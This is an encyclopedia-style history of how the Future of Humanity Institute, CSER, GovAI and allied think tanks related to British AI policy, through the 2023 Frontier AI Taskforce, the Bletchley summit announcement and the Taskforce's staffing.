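# Existential-risk research centers and Britain's 2023 turn to frontier AI safety

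## The Oxford and Cambridge risk centers and British AI policy before 2023

Existential-risk research centers study threats to the survival of humanity, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Three of the best known began in Oxford and Cambridge: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In 2023 the British government, which had favored light regulation of AI, set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, held a world summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and opened a state institute to test the most advanced models. The centers had been writing about catastrophic AI risk for years by then, and some of their ideas and people became part of these government efforts. Their contribution is hard to judge because the change came within a year of ChatGPT's release,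 when the heads of AI companies were also warning ministers. Any estimate has to start from what the centers had achieved in Whitehall by the end of 2022.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition includes futures in which people survive but can never recover, such as those under a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. It excludes most disasters, even enormous ones. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but it would not count as existential if civilization rebuilt.

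### The centers, their money and their route to Whitehall

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, founded FHI in 2005. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a book chapter on the institute, its first money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist who gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. FHI received only a small portion, enough to pay a few people for three years. Bostrom hired three researchers, including Anders Sandberg, who had trained in computational neuroscience. In its first years the group worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, with a smaller but growing interest in catastrophic risks. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection with chapters on asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology.

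AI became central to FHI's work in the early 2010s, as machine learning began to advance quickly. Bostrom had been writing a book on catastrophic risks in general, but AI, at first the subject of one chapter, became its main subject. The book became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller in which he argued that people might be unable to control a machine much more intelligent than they are. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. Musk also gave FHI money, which Ough describes as the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. In October 2015, Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies.

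Bostrom shielded his staff from teaching duties and, increasingly over the years, from pressure to publish in journals. Sandberg, whom Ough quotes, compared the institute to a greenhouse where staff raised neglected topics until others were ready to take them over. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano both spent time at FHI before helping to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind modern chatbots. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after 19 years, and blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Claims about its influence need some discounting because the people who knew it best were its own staff. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, warned that his history would be neither unbiased nor complete, and Ough relies heavily on interviews with Sandberg and Bostrom.

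CSER opened in Cambridge in 2012. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer and House of Lords member Martin Rees, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype. CSER studied a broader set of dangers than FHI did in its later years, including climate change and biological risks, and its researchers wrote for officials as well as journals. For example, when the government asked for views on a National Resilience Strategy, CSER advised it on biological risk, climate, AI and critical defense systems, and urged ministers to clarify their approach to global catastrophes.

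GovAI is the youngest of the three. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had come to Oxford from Yale, started it inside FHI in 2018, and it became an independent nonprofit in 2021. Its researchers study what governments and companies should do about AI, including which models to regulate, what developers should have to disclose, and how to track the computing power used in training. *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues 2023), a GovAI submission to the White House, describes the center's mission as building a worldwide research community to help humanity through the transition to advanced AI. The submission's biographies of its four authors show how interconnected the field was. Markus Anderljung had worked in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government. Jonas Schuett had advised the government on AI regulation and been an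 intern at Google DeepMind, and Elizabeth Seger was also affiliated with CSER.

Many of the people and much of the money came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Many of its members and funders prioritize AI risk. Its beginnings overlap with FHI's. Toby Ord, one of Bostrom's early hires, met Will Crouch (now Will MacAskill), a graduate student, in 2009, and the two founded Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge a tenth of their earnings to charities they consider effective. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest foundation, later became a major funder of both FHI and GovAI. FHI also had other sources of income. A copy of the institute's Wikipedia article on Surf Wiki lists the insurer Amlin, the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust among its largest research funders, along with Musk and the Future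 of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. According to the same article, FHI shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that began under the name Alpenglow, existed largely to get ministers' attention for academics, who are not usually good at getting it themselves. Both of its founders came from government. Angus Mercer had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development and had written speeches in the Secretary of State's office, according to CSER's profile *Angus Mercer*. Sophie Dannreuther had worked in seven departments, most recently as a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office, according to CSER's profile *Sophie Dannreuther*. Its donors came from the same circle as the centers' donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which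 distributes mainly Tallinn's money, had given it more than $2.8 million by June 2022. The grant page *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* lists a $769,000 grant for general support recommended by the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn also helped to found.

In June 2021 the think tank published *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain should prepare for extreme risks. Its eleven authors included Ord from FHI, Haydn Belfield from CSER, and Anderljung and Jade Leung from GovAI. Belfield, whose career is fairly representative of the network, had earlier been senior researcher to a Labour member of the shadow cabinet and the first development director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to his Oxford profile page, *Haydn Belfield*. The network therefore had connections to both main parties, not only to the Conservative government it was trying to persuade.

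The centers also made concrete proposals. Ord's *Written evidence (RSK0033)* recommended that Parliament press for a "three lines of defence" structure, borrowed from risk management in industry. The first line would be eight new units inside departments, each responsible for managing one type of risk day to day. The areas he named included AI safety, biological security and the electrical grid. Above the units he wanted a deputy national security adviser for extreme risks and an Office for Risk Management. FHI published the scheme as a report in 2021, a year after it proposed a national institute for biological security, according to the institute's list of *Archived Papers*. A dedicated AI safety unit in the British government had therefore been proposed about two years before the Taskforce existed, but as a small part of a general risk system that ministers did not build.

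### Official AI policy from 2016 to 2020

Most of what Parliament and ministers wrote about AI before 2023 concerned issues other than existential risk. The fullest account is *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation from GovAI itself. It dates British concern about catastrophic AI risk to around 2012, when DeepMind, a London company that Google bought two years later, was starting to produce impressive results. Lawmakers, meanwhile, were looking at bias and discrimination. In 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee worried about biased systems, called for careful scrutiny, and concluded that more study should come before any regulation. In 2017 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, advised against overarching rules for machine learning, though it thought particular uses might need limits.

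In its April 2018 report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, a House of Lords committee considered the long-term fears about AI and set them aside. It wrote that many current hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". The committee had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real opportunities and risks to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature", by which it meant biased algorithms, data protection and the market power of a few technology companies. It still asked for a voluntary code under which companies would tell people when AI was making significant or sensitive decisions about them, and it suggested that Britain hold a global summit on the ethical use of AI in London by the end of 2019. The idea of a British-hosted world summit on AI therefore has one origin in Parliament that is unconnected to existential risk.

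Government spending matched the committee's priorities. In 2018 the government created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) to advise on the responsible use of data and AI. CDEI reported that it grew from 3 staff in 2018 to 46 in 2021 and had an annual budget of £4.5 million in 2021/22. Its major reviews covered online targeting and bias in algorithmic decisions. Boris Johnson did raise the possibility of catastrophe in a speech to the UN General Assembly in 2019, a few months after becoming prime minister, when he asked whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". Ritchie and colleagues find that no policy immediately followed from the speech.

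### The passage on long-term risk in the 2021 strategy

The UK Government made its first commitment on the subject in September 2021, in its *National AI Strategy*. The *Strategy* set out a ten-year plan to make the country "a global AI superpower", and most of it covered skills, data, computing power, investment and rules friendly to innovation. Two short passages dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across nearly all intellectual tasks.

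One of them is in the introduction, under the heading "The longer term". The government first acknowledged that predictions about AI had a poor record, and that since the 1950s its promises had always seemed about twenty years off. It granted that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept", but said that concern about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". It would still focus first on existing systems, but it took "the firm stance" that it was critical to watch the technology, "to take seriously the possibility of AGI and 'more general AI'", and to steer development in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction". It then returned to nearer dangers, noting that AI could disrupt the world "long before any system 'wakes up.'"

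The other passage ends the strategy's chapter on governance, just before the final page of next steps. In it, the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unpredictable upheaval that such a system would cause in Britain and elsewhere. Researchers more often call such a system misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The strategy's next sentence is about deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on infrastructure.

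The government also made some commitments in the strategy. The Office for AI, the small policy team that ran it, would coordinate work across government "to accurately assess long term AI safety and risks", including a look at how much technical expertise the government had. Within six months, the government would set up horizon-scanning to raise its awareness of AI safety. Over a year or more, it would work with the security services, defense officials and leading researchers on ways to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. These were all commitments to watch, assess and consult, and the government stated no budget for any of them. In the same document, it reported more than £2.3 billion of public investment in AI since 2014. The items it listed included £250 million for an AI laboratory in the health service and another £250 million for self-driving and connected vehicles, but nothing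 for long-term safety.

The one person with a claim to have written these sentences is Logan Graham, a special adviser in Downing Street from July 2020 to July 2022. In a CV that he gave to the US Congress, Graham (2025) states that he "conceived of and wrote the UK National AI Strategy" and was the prime minister's lead adviser on AI. This is his own account, in the kind of document people write to get jobs, but it is consistent with his post. He finished a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford in 2020 and that year co-authored *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a paper on how AI developers could support their safety promises with evidence that outsiders can check. Belfield of CSER was also a co-author. This shows little more than that Graham was acquainted with the field, because the paper had nearly sixty authors from dozens of organizations.

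The government credited the AI Council, an expert group of business people, academics and public officials, with providing evidence for the strategy. The council met on 9 September 2021, two weeks before the strategy was published, and heard an official from the Office for AI present it. The minutes (AI Council, 2021) record members discussing timing, the coming Spending Review, the overall narrative and the need to benefit every region, with no mention of AGI or catastrophic risk. Because the minutes are brief and could easily have left out a remark, the attendance list is better evidence. It includes executives from DeepMind and BT, and Graham as an observer from Downing Street, but nobody from FHI, CSER, GovAI or CLTR. The centers' ideas therefore reached the strategy by some route other than a seat on the council.

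A more tangible trace appears in the footnotes to the UK Government's *National AI Strategy*. In the web version, the passage on "The longer term" cites *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, a paper on AI ethics by the intelligence agency GCHQ, and a magazine article by Russell and Dafoe. The article, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell 2016), was a reply to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. Dafoe and Russell wrote that many prominent experts accept that AI may pose an existential risk. They saw the danger in releasing an optimizing process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, with results that may be unpredictable and irreversible even without a "spontaneous malevolent consciousness". The strategy's line about a system that "wakes up" rather misses this point, which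 suggests that the drafters had absorbed the conclusion more than the argument. Dafoe was still at Yale when the article came out, two years before he started GovAI, so the footnote links the British government to a founder of one of the centers but not to the center's own work.

The centers seem to have reacted to the strategy as outsiders. In a joint statement, Ord and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, said they were pleased with the strategy and "delighted" by its promise to work with leading researchers on catastrophic risks. They offered their help and told the government that it must now back up its commitments with funding in the Spending Review. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, were more surprised. In a comment under *UK's new 10-year National AI Strategy released today*, one reader admired the quality of the input that the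 government had evidently received and added that it was "not something I was expecting", but nobody in the thread claimed to have provided that input.

Some effective altruists later credited *Future Proof* with the strategy's closing section on AGI. That report came out three months before the strategy, and its authors knew Whitehall well, but the claim rests only on the order of events. Most likely, a Downing Street adviser who already knew the literature wrote the sentences or kept them in, and the centers and their allies had helped make the subject respectable enough for a government document. The surviving evidence doesn't show who first proposed the sentences. Ritchie and colleagues, who work for GovAI and would have good reason to remember a success, mention only that a closing section proposed future work on these dangers. In their reading, the strategy's regulatory focus stayed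 on the issues the Lords committee had identified in 2018.

### The July 2022 paper and the end of the year

The next official paper on AI nearly reversed the emphasis. *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, published by the government in July 2022, proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, each within its own sector. Ritchie and colleagues report that it asked them to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks associated with AI", and to prefer guidance and voluntary measures to new burdens. It also held that the state should regulate the use of AI and not the technology itself. Misaligned AGI was a highly hypothetical risk in the summer of 2022, and a scheme that regulates only use does not cover dangers that arise while a model is being made, before anyone uses it.

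The two documents can be partly reconciled. A regulator of medicines or broadcasting could have done little about AGI, and the 2021 strategy had given the long-term question to the Office for AI and the security services. In practice, though, the July paper left nobody with legal powers any reason to look into that question.

GovAI's staff had been closer to this decision than to the one in 2021. In the spring of 2022 the center lent Anderljung and Schuett to the Cabinet Office's Brexit Opportunities Unit for a few months. Anderljung served there as a senior AI policy specialist, advising on Britain's regulatory approach to AI, according to *Markus Anderljung*, a profile by the Washington think tank CNAS. The two contributed to the thinking behind the July paper, but the government still told regulators to keep away from hypothetical risks. Their recommendations are not public, and they may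 have won smaller points, such as the promise to consider whether the system needed new institutions to anticipate future challenges. Even so, this is the clearest case from these years of the centers having access to government while it adopted a policy at odds with their concerns.

Two changes of prime minister then interrupted this work. Johnson announced his resignation that same month, his successor Liz Truss lasted 49 days, and Rishi Sunak took over in October. Graham, the adviser who says he wrote the strategy, left Downing Street in July. In November he joined the AI company Anthropic in San Francisco, where he built a team to test whether its models pose risks to national security.

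The centers and their allies kept making their case through ordinary channels. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the governance of AI in October 2022, and Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at CLTR, co-wrote a submission. CLTR's summary, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, argued that Britain could lead the world in managing extreme risks from AI. It also politely disagreed with the July paper, saying that Britain might need regulation that cut across sectors and anticipated problems.

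At the end of 2022, the centers had former colleagues and co-authors around Whitehall, had given evidence to Parliament, and had their concerns mentioned in a few sentences of a national strategy. But no government program, budget or unit was based on those concerns. The 46 people at CDEI worked on data and ethics, the Office for AI had a commitment to coordinate, and no official was responsible for finding out whether an advanced model was dangerous.

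## How Downing Street turned to AI safety between March and June 2023

At the start of March 2023, Britain's AI policy was still the light-touch scheme of July 2022. By 18 June, Rishi Sunak had announced a world summit on AI safety and a promise from three leading developers to give the government early access to their models. He had also put a £100 million taskforce under an investor who had publicly called for slowing the race to develop AI. Later accounts differ on who persuaded whom, and some treat separate events as one, so the exact dates matter.

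### From GPT-4 to the first Taskforce money

The government announced a taskforce on foundation models in a defense and foreign policy review on 13 March, before most of the events that people later used to explain it. Foundation models are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market, on 14 March.

In an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. As Ritchie and colleagues recount, the signers also wanted new regulatory authorities, strict certification and rules on liability for harm. The best-known signers were Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Three others had closer ties to Britain: the computer scientist Stuart Russell, CSER's director Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the London technology investor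 Ian Hogarth. Ó hÉigeartaigh's signature is the most direct link between one of the centers and the public events of that spring, but the letter was an American nonprofit's project and he was one of more than a thousand signers.

Newspapers began reporting on the letter around 29 March, the day the government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. In the foreword Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote that leaving the EU had freed Britain to become an "AI superpower". Ministers accepted that foundation models needed careful attention, but thought it "would be premature to take specific regulatory action" on them because this could stifle innovation and slow adoption. They must have settled the text before the letter became news, so the white paper wasn't a reply to it. It does show that the release of GPT-4 two weeks earlier had done little to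 change the government's position.

Hogarth went further in a *Financial Times* essay on 13 April, "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He warned against a reckless pursuit of AGI and argued that governments might have to regulate it. "We are not powerless to slow down this race," he wrote. Four days later the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the pause letter in the House of Commons and said companies should have to show that their systems were safe.

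Neither the letter nor the essay visibly influenced the next announcement. On 24 April, in the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, Sunak and Donelan gave the Taskforce its first funding and justified it almost entirely on economic grounds. They argued that Britain needed "sovereign" capabilities, meaning its own capacity in a technology that a few foreign companies dominated, and that businesses and public services needed to adopt the models quickly. Ministers cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple national productivity growth. They mentioned safety often, but mainly as a way to win enough public trust for people to use the technology.

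While ministers looked for a chair, Matt Clifford advised Sunak and Donelan on setting up the Taskforce. He was an entrepreneur who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a new state funder of high-risk science. Sifted, a news site about European startups, said at the time that his assignment concerned how foundation models could support the British economy, and interviewed him about whether Britain should have sovereign capabilities.

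Dragoș Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament who was steering the EU's AI law, thought the pause letter had been decisive. In ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), he said that Sunak began warning about AI in earnest only after it appeared. He is right about the sequence, but about eight weeks passed between the letter and the first public sign that Sunak shared its concerns, and in the meantime the government announced a program to speed up the spread of AI. If the letter did influence Sunak, it did so slowly or alongside other influences.

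### The private warnings

Some of that help came from the AI companies. The most detailed account is Dunn's *The silent coup* (2026), a *New Statesman* investigation based on dozens of interviews, most of them anonymous. One of its main figures is Henry de Zoete, a Downing Street adviser who had worked with Dominic Cummings at the Department for Education and on the campaign to leave the EU. He had also worked in Silicon Valley with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

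According to Dunn, when de Zoete arrived in Downing Street, he went to Simon Case, the cabinet secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant. He told Case that senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic had just warned the White House that they could not fully explain how their own models behaved or how dangerous they might be. De Zoete then arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. Dunn adds that in early 2023 Altman met Sunak and played him a convincing deepfake of the prime minister's voice.

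The dates in this account are uncertain. Dunn says de Zoete arrived in 2022, but the official biography, UK Government's *Henry De Zoete*, says he was the prime minister's AI adviser from 2023 to 2024. Both could be roughly right, because he had been on the board of the Cabinet Office since 2020, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. The trip to Washington is harder to date. The White House (2023) listed Altman, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, Vice President Kamala Harris and the national security adviser among those at a meeting on AI on 4 May. If de Zoete meant that meeting, he spoke to Case in May 2023, and the "same briefing" may have been the one the company heads gave in Downing Street on 24 May. If he meant an earlier visit, the companies had been warning British officials for months while the government was still announcing plans for AI adoption.

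Either way, the warning came from two American companies through an adviser who already knew the head of one of them. De Zoete is now a visiting fellow at an Oxford program on AI governance, but the connections Dunn describes from before 2023 were in Conservative politics and startups.

Dunn reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. Dunn doesn't give the month, and the briefing may have been a private session or part of the May meeting. In either case, the head of a company that was trying to build the technology was advising Sunak on a question that FHI and CSER had studied for a decade or more.

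Academics were getting a hearing at lower levels of government. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, Geoffrey Hinton, the British-born pioneer of deep learning, met Alex Burghart, then a minister in the Cabinet Office, and told him that superintelligence carried huge risks. A former official told Dunn that the government had first worried about a chatbot running amok and launching nuclear weapons. Hinton also considered that a real risk, but he worried more about persuasion. Someone present recalled him saying that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the US Capitol "just from tweeting", and asking what a superintelligence could get people to do.

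Civil servants had raised the subject by mid-May. Russell, who had earlier advised Downing Street, complained to *The Times* that ministers still favored a light touch even though their own officials had warned that AI could create an existential threat. LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023) reported his remarks on 13 May. Russell had signed the pause letter and had reason to be impatient, but he was also well placed to know what officials were telling ministers. He evidently thought their warnings were having no effect. Eleven days later, Sunak discussed the same threat with three company heads.

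### The meeting of 24 May

Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis at 10 Downing Street on 24 May, joined by Chloe Smith, who was standing in for Donelan as technology secretary. The government and the three companies published a joint statement that day, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023). The group had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats" and the voluntary safety measures the companies were considering. Sunak told the executives that Britain was well placed to lead the international discussion of guardrails, and he defended the white paper as an agile response.

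TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a livelier account of the meeting, based on two people with knowledge of it. After a polite conversation about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised the visitors by saying he wanted to talk about risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He then invited them to a safety summit Britain was planning for November, and got each to agree to let the Taskforce test new models before release.

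The declaration in this story can only be the one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak can't have meant the pause letter, because none of the three CEOs had signed it. He may have seen the extinction statement early, since its organizers must have collected hundreds of signatures before they published it, and the three CEOs could have signed by 24 May. TIME's sources, speaking some twenty months later, may also have attached a question from a later conversation to the meeting that everyone remembered. More importantly, the joint statement shows that Sunak and the CEOs were discussing existential threats, and saying so in public, before the extinction statement came out. Its publication therefore can't have put the subject on his agenda, though a private draft could have.

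Sunak's visitors also had less reason to be surprised than TIME suggests. Altman and Amodei had discussed AI at the White House less than three weeks earlier. If Dunn's sources are right, their companies had asked governments to listen to this kind of warning. They may not have expected a prime minister so keen on technology companies to press them on it.

In the GovAI history by Ritchie and colleagues, the three CEOs discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. The history's only source for this is a 2024 *Politico* article. In TIME's account, Sunak already had a summit in mind and issued an invitation to it. Both accounts can be true of the same conversation, particularly if officials had already discussed the idea with the companies. The joint statement doesn't mention a summit, and it attributes the case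 for British leadership to Sunak. GovAI would have had every reason to record any part the centers played in the summit's origins, but its history doesn't mention one.

The joint statement does not mention the promise of access to models either. The CEOs agreed to "work closely" with the Taskforce, but in a passage about using AI to improve public services. The statement also said the Taskforce would help develop approaches to AI safety that would inform those of other countries, an early hint of its new purpose. Sunak may have obtained the promise at the meeting before anyone was ready to publish it, or the companies may have agreed to it over the following weeks.

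Two days later Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, in Darlington. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023), they discussed growth, the white paper, and how to balance "the right regulatory guardrails" with innovation. The government did not mention existential threats this time. In late May, Downing Street was still pursuing both lines, and the emphasis depended on the visitor.

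### The extinction statement and the June announcements

The statement of 30 May called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely. *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) reported that more than 350 scientists and industry leaders had signed by the following day. It still described the British government as "keenly light touch".

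Within a week, on 5 June, Clifford told TalkTV that the near-term risks were "pretty scary" because people could use existing AI to devise recipes for biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. He said the existential risk arises once "we effectively create a new species" more intelligent than humans. The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons within two years* (2023) reported that he put a two-year timescale for computers to surpass people at the "bullish end of the spectrum". Six weeks earlier, the government had introduced him as an adviser on a program for sovereign capability and adoption.

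Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, while visiting Washington. In the government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, he promised that countries, companies and researchers would meet in the autumn and agree measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks. The government cited the previous week's warning about extinction, although it credited the warning to "dozens" of experts. It also mentioned the G7 summit in Hiroshima and the meeting with the three CEOs. The announcement included approving quotations from Hassabis, Amodei and executives from Microsoft, Palantir and the British AI company Faculty, but none from academics.

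The government also used the announcement to promote Britain as a place to do business. It pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had opened London offices the month before, and reported that Palantir would make Britain its European headquarters for AI development. Sunak needed American support as well, and BNN Bloomberg (2023) later observed that his effort to win President Biden's backing for the summit showed Britain to be the junior partner. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today in October that Sunak had chosen existential risk as the summit's subject to avoid duplicating work in bodies such as the G7.

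Five days after the announcement, Sunak opened his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) with the number of billion-dollar startups in Britain and the attractions of its tax system. He then turned to risk, saying that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". He announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. TIME reports that his staff had negotiated this phrase with the companies but not its technical meaning, and that a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what it would allow them to do.

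### The Taskforce's purpose in April and in June

In the speech, Sunak also recast the Taskforce's budget as AI safety funding. "With £100 million for our expert taskforce," he said, "we're dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government." He and Donelan had announced the same £100 million seven weeks earlier for infrastructure and procurement. As late as 7 June, the government's summit announcement still described the unit as a taskforce to help "build and adopt the next generation of safe AI".

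Ministers completed the change on 18 June, when they named Hogarth as chair in the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. They kept the taskforce's name but changed the description of its work.

| | Announcement of 24 April | Announcement of 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption" of foundation models | "vital AI safety research", alongside seizing opportunities |
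| First task | Pilots in public services within six months | Safety research in the run-up to the summit |
| Why safety matters | Public and business trust, and so adoption | Risks that need research and international guardrails |
| Role of companies | Partners in building and spreading the technology | Suppliers of early or priority access for safety research |
| Leadership | Clifford advising until a chair arrives | Hogarth as chair |

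The contrast between April and June is partly one of emphasis. In April Donelan had already called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop, and had promised that the Taskforce would prioritize it. The government had also spoken of becoming a "global standard bearer for AI safety". In June ministers still expected the Taskforce to build British capabilities and help the economy grow. It kept the same budget, was still modeled on the unit that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and still reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

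The meaning of "safe" had changed, though. In April a safe model was chiefly one that a hospital or a school could rely on. None of the Taskforce's stated tasks required finding out whether a model was dangerous. By June the developers had agreed to open their models for safety research, and the government wrote of "unique safety challenges" that the Taskforce would identify and tackle. Safety research had replaced the public-service pilots as the most urgent job.

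Hogarth's appointment confirmed the new direction. The government listed his startup, his venture capital fund, his visiting professorship at University College London and the annual *State of AI* report he had co-written since 2018. It did not mention the pause letter or his nine-week-old essay. Hogarth was more direct, and described AI safety as a field that "until now has been under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated". He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. A signer of the pause letter now led the government's work on advanced AI, but his route to the job was closer to Clifford's than to an academic's, because he was an investor with long-standing connections across the industry.

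Downing Street's turn to AI safety did not change its policy on regulation. Sunak told London Tech Week that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, but he proposed no new rules, and the white paper remained the government's policy. Tudorache later said it made no sense to recognize a substantial risk from AI and then "do nothing about it". His criticism overlooks the Taskforce and the summit, but it is accurate about the law. OpenAI had promised early access voluntarily, and at the end of June no British AI statute required it to keep that promise.

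## Who advised and staffed the Frontier AI Taskforce

When Ian Hogarth took over the Taskforce in June 2023, its parent ministry employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI models. By the end of October, he had a research team, an advisory board and eleven partner organizations. Some journalists saw these appointments as proof that a movement and an industry had captured British policy. The appointments are also a good test of how much influence the research centers themselves had in government, since people's careers are easier to trace than the spread of ideas.

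### The people in the progress reports

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced an advisory board of seven in its first progress report, on 7 September. Three members worked in national security: Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Matt Clifford became vice chair. Helen Stokes-Lampard was a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Only two members, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, were AI researchers. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Christiano had run a safety team at OpenAI and then co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want.

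Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became the Taskforce's research director and kept his university post. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan its research program before the summit. Ollie Ilott, a civil servant who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, became the Taskforce's director. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the only researcher there when Hogarth arrived, had paused his PhD in April to advise Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary.

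The list includes two Oxford and Cambridge academics, but a post at either university doesn't by itself link someone to FHI or CSER. Both universities employ thousands of researchers, and very few of them have anything to do with the centers. The table therefore separates people who worked at a center from people who only worked at the same university, shared its funders or co-authors, or shared its concern about AI. It also includes the main later appointments at AISI, which took over the Taskforce's work in November 2023. "None known" marks people whose official descriptions mention no tie of any kind.

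| Person | Role and date | Main or previous post | Link to FHI, CSER or GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair, June 2023 | Technology investor | Shared concern only |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Adviser to the technology secretary, April 2023 | PhD student at Cambridge | Same university; co-author of a CSER affiliate |
| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board, September 2023 | Professor in Montreal | Shared funder |
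| Paul Christiano | Advisory board, September 2023 | ARC, earlier OpenAI | FHI research associate, alongside other jobs |
| Matt Clifford | Vice chair of the board, September 2023 | Investor; chair of a state research agency | Shared concern only |
| Matt Collins | Advisory board, September 2023 | Deputy national security adviser | None known |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Advisory board, September 2023 | Director of GCHQ | None known |
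| Alex van Someren | Advisory board, September 2023 | Chief scientific adviser for national security | None known |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Advisory board, September 2023 | Family doctor | None known |
| Ollie Ilott | Director, September 2023 | Downing Street official | None known |
| Yarin Gal | Research director, September 2023 | Associate professor at Oxford | Same university only |
| David Krueger | Research planning, September 2023 | Assistant professor at Cambridge | Same university; CSER research affiliate; shared funders |
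| Jade Leung | Governance expert, October 2023; chief technology officer by May 2024 | OpenAI | Worked at a center: helped to found GovAI |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Social harms expert, October 2023 | Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit | None known |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, February 2024 | Google DeepMind | Shared concern only |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director, February 2024 | Professor at Oxford | Same university only |
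| Shahar Avin | Secondment, 2024 | CSER | Worked at a center |

Of the twelve people in place by September 2023, none had made a career at one of the centers. Christiano and Krueger came closest, and both held titles somewhere between a job and an honorary position. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, called Christiano an "FHI Research Associate" in its newsletter when he joined OpenAI as an intern (MIRI 2016). He still had the title five years later, when Filan (2021) introduced him on a podcast about AI risk. By then he had led a team at OpenAI, left and started ARC, so FHI can't have taken up much of his time. Hogarth did not mention the FHI title in the first progress report.

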